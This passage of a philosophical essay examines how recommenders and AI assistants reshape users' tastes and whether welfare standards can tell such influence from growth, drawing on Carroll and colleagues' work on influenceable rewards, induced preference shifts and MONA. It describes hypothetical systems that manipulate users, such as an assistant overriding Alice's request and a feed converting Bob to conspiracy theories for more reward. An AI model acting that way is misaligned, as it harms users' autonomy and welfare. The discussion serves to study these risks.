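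Defenders of the standard could add a step that restores lost tastes, but they would need a reason for it. The philosopher David Enoch argues that they lack a good reason to idealize a person's desires at all. He compares idealizing to changing the battery in a watch, which people do because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and nobody would have a reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires first. Enoch suspects that idealizers adjust the procedure to get answers they already believe.

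Sobel answers that informed desires have authority because they respond to the option as it really is. This justifies correcting what Maria believes about documentaries, but not replacing a taste that responds accurately to them. Anyone who restores her old taste on the grounds that variety is good for her has decided what is good for her without consulting her desires, which is what Enoch accuses idealizers of doing. So the best defense of idealization against Enoch also limits what the standard can detect.

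Brandt's test has a similar limit. On one reading in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, any desire that survives the therapy counts as rational, even if it survives because the conditioning was too strong for facts to undo and not because the person has good grounds for it. On this reading, a recommender could make a desire rational by reinforcing it strongly enough.

A reflective user may even approve of the change afterward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. Alice then endorses what the assistant did, although she might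 have been horrified by it when she made the request.

Another of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a conspiracy theorist if he did, and would then want to see them all the time. Each showing scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his altered ones. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur loses 100 points at the first showing and gains 100 at each later one. If it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

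Idealization helps with Bob, because correct information would undermine the beliefs that draw him to conspiracy theories. It also helps with Alice if she has come to underrate the risks of her diet. Carroll and colleagues' model combines beliefs, emotions and preferences in a single "cognitive state", whereas the idealized-preference standard separates them and corrects only the mistakes. If Alice knows the risks but has come to care more about enjoying her lunch than about her health, she has no mistake to correct and still approves on reflection.

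Alice's approval could be right. People whose parents dragged them to the opera until they loved it are often grateful, and few of us would dismiss their love of opera. Carroll and colleagues note that giving an example a different story, without changing its mathematical structure, can make the same influence seem desirable. But Alice's approval doesn't help us distinguish an assistant that relieved her needless worry from one that wore her down, because either could leave her with a preference she would keep after learning all the facts.

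*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system induced from the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment, which the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. Maria's taste for thrillers might be informed and endorsed, but her ability to revise it depends partly on what else she gets to see, which reflection can't provide.

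### Whose tastes does the advisor have?

To compare evenings with documentaries and evenings without them, an advisor must know what both are like. Sobel's earlier article, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, objects to the theory on the grounds that some knowledge of a life may come only from living it, and that living one life can make a person unfit to judge another. *Against Utilitarianism*, which outlines Sobel's argument and the replies to it, lists the ways an advisor might try to gather the experience. She could live the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then be judging each life from a standpoint very different from the one she had while living it.

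Connie Rosati raises a related objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness means either cultivating certain sensibilities or losing them, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

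Maria's choice is less momentous, but it has the same structure. She has lost the ability to become absorbed in a documentary, and without it she can't know what that absorption is like. An advisor with Maria's present tastes can know every fact about a film and still find it boring, so she will probably approve of the narrowing. An advisor who has the lost ability can appreciate what Maria is missing and so detect the narrowing, but she is no longer just Maria with better information. Rosati's other objection then applies: people may not care what an advisor with different concerns wants for them. In her example, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to. Maria has the same grounds to ignore an advisor whose taste for documentaries she lacks.

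Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove that such an advisor is impossible, and that whether ordinary people would care about the advice is an empirical question. He also thinks a more modest theory could escape her objections by requiring only that people know everything they are capable of knowing. Fumagalli likewise defends informed preferences while granting that critics have cast doubt on ideal ones. The modest version is easier to apply but less likely to detect a lost taste, because what Maria can learn about a documentary by watching it depends on the tastes she brings to it now.

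*Against Utilitarianism* describes two further replies. Stephen Campbell accepts that the advisor's comparisons will be rough, because ordinary comparisons are rough too, even between flavors of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that an advisor can assess a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view. If Tupa is right, Maria's advisor could know that Maria would start enjoying documentaries again within a month, and how much, without sharing her taste. The advisor would still have to weigh that future enjoyment against the thrillers Maria would give up, and could base that judgment only on Maria's present concerns.

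Those concerns may include personal ideals as well as a taste in films. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by treating such ideals as part of what motivates a person. Maria may still want to be someone who is curious about the world. If the year of thrillers hasn't weakened that ideal too, her advisor can object to the narrowing on that basis.

Yudkowsky would prefer an advisor to judge his possible futures by his current values, and he rejects the idea that it has to feel what each future self would feel. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want that foreseeable craving to count as a reason to give him the drug. This rule protects Maria on the day she subscribes, because an advisor with her original tastes can foresee the year of thrillers and reject it. A year later, the service has shaped her current values, so an advisor following the same rule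 may approve what it would have rejected at the start.

Railton suggests that we could work out what a fully informed person would want by following many small changes in belief, one after another. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, and calls that a big "if". A recommender largely controls the order in which its users come across things. Someone who discovers good documentaries before she falls for thrillers may end up with different desires from someone who learns the same facts a year later.

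### How much of the old taste has to return?

The invented feed with ten slots a day illustrates this problem. At the start, the user is expected to click on 3.6 items a day in the original, even feed and 3.2 in the later feed, which has nine items from A and one from B. A year later, the expected clicks are 2.9 a day in the original feed and 7.6 in the later one.

Suppose that full information and reflection undo a fraction r of the change in the user's tastes. If r is 0, the idealized user has the tastes of the user a year later, and if r is 1, she has the tastes of the user at the start. Category A's click probability rose from 0.30 to 0.80 over the year, so for the idealized user it is 0.80 − 0.50r. Adjusting all five categories in this way gives the expected clicks:

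original feed = 2.9 + 0.7r

later feed = 7.6 − 4.4r

The original feed wins only if 2.9 + 0.7r is greater than 7.6 − 4.4r, which requires r to be above about 0.92. Reflection would therefore have to undo more than nine tenths of the year's change. At an r of 0.8, B is again the user's favorite category, with a click probability of 0.48 compared with 0.40 for A. But the later feed, with its nine items from A, still wins by 4.1 clicks to 3.5, because the original feed gives six of its ten slots to the three categories she likes less than A.

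Reviving the lost tastes would not be enough to make the idealized user prefer the original feed. Suppose she regains all her old interest in B, C, D and E but keeps her new enthusiasm for A. The original feed would then get 4.6 clicks and the later feed 7.7. For the original feed to get more clicks, A's click probability would have to fall below about 0.36, close to where it began. So even an advisor who knows everything the user is missing might prefer the later feed, unless learning the facts would also take away most of the user's pleasure in A.

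The calculation assumes that every click stands for the same amount of value, that these values simply add up and that the user has no wish for variety. On these assumptions a narrow feed looks good to almost anyone. Even the user at the start would get more clicks from ten items of B (5.0) than from the original feed (3.6). Relaxing the assumptions makes narrowing much easier to detect:

| What a click is worth | The original feed wins if r is |
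|---|---|
| The same in every case | above 0.92 |
| Half as much for A as for the other categories | above 0.57 |
| 20 percent less for each further item from the same category that day | above 0.47 |
| 50 percent less for each further item from the same category that day | anything, even 0 |

Clicks on A might be worth less than other clicks if, for example, the user regrets many of them afterwards. But if the user's tastes stay exactly as they were at the end of the year, the original feed is better only if a click on A is worth less than about a sixth of a click on anything else.

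The last two rows describe a user who gets tired of more of the same. If each further item from a category is worth half as much as the one before, nine items from A are together worth just under twice as much as the first. The original feed then scores higher, about 2.2 to 2.0, even for a user whose tastes have fully changed. The standard detects the narrowing without restoring any lost taste, because the user still wants variety within her day. But a wish for variety is also a preference, and a year of nearly uniform slates might weaken it. The first row describes a user who has become content with repetition.

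Nobody has measured r for real users, and it probably varies with the cause of the change. If someone stopped clicking on local news because she forgot that it covers her own street, one reminder might restore most of her interest, but if she stopped because she had grown used to faster and funnier material, she might agree with the reminder and still not click.

### Clicks as evidence of what is good for people

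Deployed recommenders predict how users will respond, not what they would want if they were better informed and more reflective. Designers often describe this as learning what users prefer. In the usual account, a recommender estimates a user's preferences and uses them to find items that are good for that user, which treats satisfying preferences as the measure of welfare. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) call this justification defective. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent view of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that most of it therefore lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. Instead, it relies loosely on economic theories that decades of behavioral science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter, and they outline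 a research program to supply the missing foundations.

Khosrowi and Beck doubt whether the system has information about the right preferences. This problem is separate from ratification, because even a designer who knew what every user would want on reflection could still end up ratifying tastes that the system had produced.

Fumagalli is more optimistic about preferences, but his defense offers little support for click prediction. He holds that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off when those preferences meet certain conditions of information and consistency, and a click alone doesn't show that they do. One method he discusses, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, stays close to observed choices. Under this method, one option is better for a person than another if the person never picks the other when both are available. If the person's choices vary with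 conditions that have no bearing on welfare, the method leaves the comparison open unless some of the choices are demonstrable mistakes.

Suppose Maria chose documentaries over thrillers last January and now chooses thrillers over documentaries. If her year of thriller recommendations had no bearing on welfare, both choices count and the method cannot rank the two genres. If only her recent choices count, it ranks thrillers higher. Before applying the method, an analyst must decide whether the year changed what is good for Maria or only how she behaves, which is the question in dispute.

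Yudkowsky's procedure has a comparable difficulty when the AI separates values from beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and with context. If so, there may be no settled set of wants for the AI to find by correcting a person's mistakes. The paper also cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about inferring preferences from behavior. Even if an AI favors simple explanations, it can't tell plausible accounts of a person from absurd ones that fit the same behavior, such as that the person is trying to frustrate their own preferences.

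Maria's viewing history could mean that she has lost interest in documentaries or that she wrongly expects them to be dull. Better information would bring her back to documentaries only in the second case. An AI with only this history could not tell which explanation was true, so it could not work out what she would want on reflection.

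## Can the preference standard be saved by choosing which preferences count?

A defender of the idealized-preference standard could concede that a year of thrillers has made Maria's tastes suspect, and judge the film service by other preferences of hers. These could be the tastes she had when she subscribed, the tastes she would have developed without the service, her wishes about what her tastes should be, or only those tastes whose origins she accepts. This defense works only if the chosen preferences are free of the service's influence and Maria has some reason to care about them now. It is hard to find preferences that meet both conditions.

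### The tastes she started with

Nothing the service did during the year could have affected what Maria wanted on the day she subscribed. If she enjoyed documentaries then, a slate without them counts as a loss, even if she is content later. The service also gets no credit for making her easier to please.

But people often have good reasons to change their tastes. Suppose the service had shown Maria a few silent films, which bored her at first and which she now loves. Judged by her original tastes, every silent film she has watched since was a mistake. Carroll and colleagues (2024), who also provided the examples of Alice's diet and Bob's conspiracy theories, describe a more serious case. Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns when he first uses a therapy chatbot. If developers record what he values at that point and train the chatbot to maximize it, the chatbot will probably encourage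 those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Updating the record from time to time might not help, because a user whose values the system has kept from changing may simply report the same values again.

Serving a person's initial preferences can even lead them to abandon those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original preference for poetry.

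The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary, since Maria had used other services before this one, and a single measurement may reflect an odd mood. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2025 paper on training AI with human feedback, criticizes relying on snapshots of people's moral preferences and points out that repeated measurements can show whether and how they change.

Using the user's initial preferences as the standard can show that tastes have shifted, but it doesn't protect variety. In the invented feed with ten slots a day, the user initially prefers the original feed to the later one, but would prefer ten items from category B to either. A designer who served those initial tastes would therefore fill the feed with a single category, making it narrower than the feed the user ended up with.

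### The tastes she would have had anyway

Maria's tastes would have changed over the year even without the service. If a new baby would have put her off long documentaries anyway, it seems unfair to blame the service for that. A defender of the preference standard can therefore compare her present tastes with those she would have developed without the service.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a way to check a recommender before its release. The researchers train a model on records of slates and choices to predict how users' tastes would develop under the new recommender. They then compare the prediction with "safe shifts", changes in taste that the designers trust not to be a problem. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm, because no list of safe shifts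 will include every acceptable change.

Carroll and colleagues use two kinds of safe shift. One is no change from users' initial preferences. The other is "natural" change, ideally toward the tastes users would develop if they had access to everything and could take it all in. Since no such users exist, the researchers use a recommender that picks items at random to approximate having no recommender.

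To measure the difference, they take each item the user chose and value it twice:

difference = Σ (value by the user's actual tastes − value by the safe tastes)

If tonight's thriller scores 0.9 by Maria's present tastes and 0.2 by her original tastes, the evening adds 0.7 to the total.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' tastes directly. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and nearly all the tastes start near the same point. The users drift toward tastes that their slates make convenient. This rule comes from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users choose more predictably when their tastes are at either of two places on the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

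A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' tastes to one region of the circle. A recommender trained for immediate engagement had a similar but much weaker effect. With random slates, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. Carroll and colleagues also trained versions whose reward gave equal weight to engagement, the users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have had with random slates. The table shows the average scores from 1,000 simulated runs.

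| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By tastes under random slates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with safe shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The second row is an example of ratification. The long-term engagement recommender scores highest of the four when judged by the tastes users ended up with, but slightly below zero (−0.08) when judged by the tastes they started with. Adding the safe shifts raises the score by initial tastes to 6.21 and lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent.

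The total in the last column deserves less weight because it adds up the same three quantities that the last two recommenders were rewarded for. Their high totals show that the training worked, but not that it made anyone better off. The last recommender's items also score higher by users' initial tastes than by their current ones, which would be consistent with lock-in.

These scores use the simulation's true tastes. A company would have to estimate tastes from clicks, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a model that had learned only from slates and choices. It ranked the recommenders in the same order but overrated the one trained for long-term engagement, giving it 1.28 by initial tastes instead of −0.08. The model also needed an assumption about how choices reflect tastes, which might be wrong for real users. In addition, the researchers had deliberately set up the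 simulation so that changing users' tastes would benefit a recommender.

### Is a random feed neutral?

A random recommender has no strategy, but it still depends on the catalogue. If nine tenths of a platform's videos are celebrity clips, a random slate of ten will contain nine of them on average. What creators upload therefore shapes the tastes people develop from such slates, and creators upload what the existing recommender rewards.

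Random slates can also change people in ways few people would call safe. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, partisans became more polarized when they saw articles from the other side, and random recommendations showed them many such articles. If real users reacted that way, a comparison with random slates would count some polarization as natural and penalize a recommender that prevented it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call penalizing the wrong kinds of shift promising but find random slates an unsatisfactory baseline. Without her film service, Maria wouldn't watch films at random. She would ask her sister, borrow from the library or watch whatever was on television, and each would shape her tastes too. Carroll and colleagues (2024) list other baselines that social media researchers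 have tried: chronological feeds, rival recommenders and no platform at all. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since the experiment on X suggests that it can keep showing posts from accounts that people followed because of the algorithm.

Better data could reduce these problems, but even a perfect estimate would leave two others. First, a person's natural course may be bad. If someone would have drifted into compulsive gambling, an app that changes his preferences helps him, yet the change counts as a deviation from this baseline. Second, Maria may have no reason to care about the estimate. Even if she would have become a boxing fan without the service, she didn't lead that life, so it gives her no reason to watch boxing tonight.

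### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes in taste from unwelcome ones. A user may be glad of a change that a recommender caused, so a designer has to learn which preferences the user wants to have (their meta-preferences). Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably welcome a service that brought this about.

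People also care about how their preferences change. They generally approve of learning and disapprove of manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that a user whose inferred tastes include a love of 1970s musicals could say whether they accept that taste.

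This approach handles growth better than relying on initial preferences does. If Maria wanted to broaden her tastes, the silent films count in the service's favor. It also detects a problem with the year of thrillers if she still wishes she were someone who watched documentaries. She actually has this wish, unlike the counterfactual taste for boxing.

There is some evidence that such wishes can survive heavy use of a product. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. After years with a phone, these people evidently still wanted to use it less. But the experiment measured time, and people may be less aware of losing variety than of losing time.

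Meta-preferences can only serve as a check if they don't change along with the tastes they are supposed to judge. The economist David George argued more generally that welfare judgments remain possible as long as second-order preferences don't move in tandem with first-order ones. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than tastes. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could aim to change a user's meta-preferences first and then change their tastes with apparent permission. They don't know how easy that would be.

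*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, depending on the experimental condition, and that the shifts lasted for at least 14 days. Judging an action immoral isn't the same as wanting to have different tastes, but people's views about what is admirable or shameful affect which of their own tastes they approve of. The result therefore weakens the assumption that a system can't change these views, and suggests that changing them may not be very hard.

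Even meta-preferences that a system hasn't influenced shouldn't always take priority. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Maria, for example, may love thrillers and have only a faint wish to be the kind of person who watches documentaries, perhaps because her friends do. They also observe that the idealized-preference standard already depends on meta-preferences. It favors what people want when they are calm and have time to think, but some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. Choosing any set of ideal conditions therefore means judging which preferences a person should trust.

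### How the taste arose

Another option is to count a preference only if the person would not reject the way it came about. The philosopher John Christman proposed a well-known test of this kind in his work on autonomy. He counts a desire as a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had paid attention to the process. The test also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect and that she isn't deceiving herself.

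Maria's taste for thrillers might fail this test. The service treated her habit of saving documentaries for a quieter evening as a lack of interest and removed them. She would probably have objected if she had noticed this at the time. If so, her present enjoyment doesn't count in the service's favor, even if an advisor who shared her tastes would approve of it. Of the four ways to choose preferences, this is the most direct answer to ratification because it tests the process that makes the preferences suspect.

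It is less clear which processes people should be able to reject. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unnoticed influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. But most people have never noticed how they came to like the songs their parents played in the car, and a rule that discounted every preference with an unnoticed origin would leave very few that count.

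Many of those tastes would still count under Brown's account of authenticity. It requires that people understand themselves and act on desires they endorse, but has no direct requirement about where those desires came from. Brown argues that current recommenders often fail to serve the desires people endorse, because clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what people want to want. But recommenders can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. She hadn't asked for this influence, but it seems to have helped her understand herself. A standard based on what she had previously said she wanted to watch could have counted it as a failure.

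Brown also shows why people may misjudge the history of a taste. In an invented example, Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts to see less of her relatives. In fact, the system chose the posts mainly because of her neighborhood, so the conservative side of herself that she has rejected may not exist. A history test needs the true history, which even the engineers of current recommenders often can't supply.

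Assistants leave a written record, which makes part of the history easier to check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out categories for conversations in which an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic values. One sign is that the user adopts a confident moral verdict without examining it critically. A transcript can show whether the user asked for reasons or pushed back, but usually not what the user's authentic values were.

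The test also has the same weakness as meta-preferences, because a system can change what people are willing to accept. Alice's assistant soothed her worries about unhealthy food until she ate it without guilt. If she now thinks that soothing is a good way to lose a worry, she won't reject the process. Christman's conditions help if the assistant dulled her ability to reflect, but not if she reflects as well as ever and cares about different things. Even when a taste does fail the test, the defender needs something to replace it. If they discount Maria's love of thrillers, they have to go back to her initial tastes, her counterfactual ones or her meta-preferences to work out what a good evening for her would be.

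### Adding up Bob's preferences

Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide a way to compare several of these choices in one model. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function, which gives each action a score. In their "dynamic reward" model, the scores also depend on the person's cognitive state, written θ, and the AI's actions can change θ. The same action can then score well under one state's reward function and badly under another's. The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under the reward functions of all the states the person could reach.

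Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. Before his conversion, he gives +10 to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. After it, he gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to being shown more. One showing converts him, and he reverts when the showings stop. Over ten steps, the totals depend entirely on whose scores count:

| Whose scores count | Never show | Always show |
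|---|---|---|
| Bob before conversion, at every step | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob after conversion, at every step | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

The last row is the real-time objective, which Carroll and colleagues consider closest to what recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximize. They compare it with seven other objectives.

| Objective | What it counts | What it recommends for Bob | Main weakness |
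|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His scores at each moment | Convert him | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final | His scores at the end, for all steps | Convert him | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial | His scores at the start, for all steps | Leave him alone, unless he starts out converted | Locks people in |
| Natural shifts | The scores he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Rules out improving on the natural course |
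| Constrained real-time | His current scores, if the system doesn't alter their natural course | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | His immediate reaction | Leave him alone, unless he is already converted | Misses later harm |
| Privileged | One set of scores that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to pick the set |
| Unanimous | Only policies that every version of him rates at least as highly as inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

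If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the initial objective keeps him one. If he recovers by chance, the system's best policy is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. The idealized-preference standard corresponds to the privileged objective, with the preferences Bob would have if fully informed as the correct set. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if someone has picked the right set, but the model can't identify that set.

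They proposed the unanimous objective themselves and call it ParetoUD. It resembles a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, under which a nudge is acceptable if the person judges it beneficial both before and after. A good language course would pass if the student wanted to learn and was later glad to have done so. For Bob, the objective permits only inaction, since his unconverted self rates showing him any conspiracy content as worse. His converted self would rate inaction as terrible, but this makes no difference because inaction is the default that every other policy has to beat. That result seems right for conspiracy theories but less so for an invented user called Diana.

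Diana is tired, and her AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the feed to convert Bob, yet a rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike.

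Taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves value, as Pettigrew has proposed for such decisions, doesn't help, because whoever sets the weights must already know which self to trust. With Bob's numbers, leaving him alone scores higher only if his unconverted self gets more than about 65 percent of the weight. The same threshold applies to Diana's tired self. The two selves' scores may also not share a scale. If unconverted Bob exaggerated his objections to get his way, converted Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in return.

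Defenders of idealization can reply that a fuller description would separate Bob from Diana, because his later scores rest on false beliefs and hers don't. That works for Bob, but it doesn't separate Diana from Maria, whose love of thrillers involves no false belief either. People who approve of Diana's change and regret Maria's are probably relying on a view about what is good for a person, such as health or a wide range of interests, and they didn't get that view from either woman's preferences.

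Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people, and eight failures don't rule out a ninth objective that works. Their model also scores actions, not changes in preference, so it can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, and they suggest adding them. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of what is optimal.

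### How far ahead the system plans

If the problem comes from systems changing people now to get more reward later, designers could try shortening the systems' planning horizon. Under the real-time objective, a two-step horizon works for Bob, because converting him yields a total reward of 0 (−100 + 100) and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so the system would convert him.

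Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. Longer planning also makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system can't learn a ten-step strategy from training that covers only five steps.

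But planning further ahead can also remove the incentive to show clickbait. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait because it gets more engagement at first, even though it later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. So no single planning length is safe against every kind of influence.

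*MONA* (2025) analyzes a training method that combines short-term optimization with some foresight. The AI learns only from the immediate result of each action and from an overseer's approval, which can take later effects into account. The paper proves that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all of them. The method would therefore remove the incentive to change someone's tastes gradually. It wouldn't prevent changes that occur as a side effect, which Carroll and colleagues also count as influence. And if the overseer judges actions by what users want, the overseer must still decide which preferences count.

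### Replies since 2024

Later papers have tended to build on this problem without claiming to have solved it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form their preferences partly through interaction with an AI, the AI helps produce the signals it is supposed to follow. It also points out that if people have preferences at several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority, and that a snapshot can misrepresent someone's longer-term commitments. It suggests that alignment research adapt existing ways of representing such preferences. A richer record could show that Maria's nightly choices conflict with her longer-term commitments, but someone would still have to decide which counts.

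*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how closely AI systems should follow the values of a population whose circumstances change and whose members differ from and influence one another. This matters for systems with millions of users, but an AI can shift a population's norms just as it can shift one person's tastes.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* concludes that the more power a system has over how people form their preferences, the less their clicks and purchases reveal about their welfare, and the more evidence its operators should have to provide. The paper's requirements include users' endorsement on reflection, disclosure of the influence, ways to contest and reverse it, and measures of well-being that don't depend on engagement. On this view, Maria's approval would still be evidence in the film service's favor, but the service would also need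 evidence that didn't depend on the tastes it had shaped.

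## What does judging by the range of options add?

The films that Maria, the imaginary subscriber, is able to watch don't depend on tastes that the service has shaped. The capability approach centers on this kind of ability. In Crooked Timber's *The helicopter view* (2014), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen on evaluating people's achievements and freedoms by their "actual ability" to do or be what they have reason to value. Robeyns calls the approach a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being or justice, so it has no formula for scoring a feed.

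A well-known example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* contrasts a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning in that respect. But their capabilities differ, because the person who is fasting could eat and has chosen not to, while the starving person has no such choice.

What a person can do with a resource depends on conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "conversion factors". London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give the example of a two-story house, which is safe shelter for someone with strong legs but may not be for the same person in old age. Similarly, if Maria and her neighbor pay for the same film catalogue, but Maria understands one language and the neighbor understands three, the neighbor has more films to choose from.

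### Learning not to want

One argument for looking at capabilities is that people adjust their wants to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster described one such adjustment, known as sour grapes after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, tells himself they are sour and no longer wants them. According to Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought people do this unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something they can't have.

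Sen was concerned about people in severe poverty. Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can still score high on happiness or satisfied desires after learning to hope for little and enjoy small mercies. Nussbaum uses the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has led people not to want the basic capabilities on her list. If we judged people's situation by their satisfaction, we would find less wrong with it the more they had adjusted to it.

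The capability approach avoids this by examining what people are able to do. Whether a person can get enough to eat depends on food, money, health and local conditions, and it doesn't change if she gives up hope of a good meal. Similarly, whether a feed leaves its readers able to become well informed about local politics doesn't depend on whether they still care about the subject. An evaluator can therefore work out what a user can find without knowing how much of the change in her tastes she would undo on reflection.

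But the fox can't get the grapes, while Maria can find a documentary by searching. She probably never felt the frustration Elster describes, and her interest more likely faded because she no longer comes across documentaries. Adaptive preferences are a good reason not to rely on people's satisfaction alone, but they don't show that a feed changes tastes the way poverty does.

### When everything stays searchable

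In the invented feed with ten slots a day, categories C, D and E disappear from the slate but stay searchable, so the feed can have narrowed only the user's effective options, not her nominal ones. A feed can reduce effective options by affecting what the user knows about, how much effort a choice takes, how well she can choose and what she does out of habit.

Even people who have heard of an option may wrongly believe that it isn't open to them or that they shouldn't choose it. Robeyns points out that someone with such a belief may have a capability but not use it.

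The effort of finding something depends on whether the system recommends it. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) describes recommendations as nudges because they reduce the effort of searching, suggest alternatives and can draw attention to particular features. Users could find an item from category C at a glance in the original feed, but they have to search for it in the later one. It is still no harder to find than it would be in a catalogue with no recommender.

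Skill at choosing matters because a search for "documentary" may return five hundred titles. Someone who has watched many documentaries can tell from a description which ones she might like. Someone who has seen none for a year may have lost track of what is new, and someone who joined the service after the slate narrowed may never have learned to choose.

Habit is harder to classify. Suppose two users have identical click records. One always opens the feed and never searches, but knows what else there is and could easily look for it. The other sits down every evening to find something different and is still scrolling an hour later. The first resembles the person who fasts, and the second is closer to the person who starves, though with far less at stake.

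A change of taste therefore doesn't shrink a capability set by itself. If Maria could pick a good documentary in a minute but would rather watch a thriller, she still has the option. If the year of thrillers also left her unaware of what documentaries exist or unable to judge them, she has lost some of that option.

### A formal model

London and Heidari express the capability approach in mathematical terms, in order to define when an AI system really helps someone. They describe a person's functionings as the result of how that person uses resources:

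b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is a list of what the person does and is. The resources x include information as well as money and goods. The social conditions s include roads, libraries and customs, and the personal characteristics c include eyesight and literacy. The function f is the way the person uses the resources. At the moment of choice, the person can decide on f and, within limits, on x, but not on s or c. The person's freedom, Q, is the set of every b they could achieve by varying x and f.

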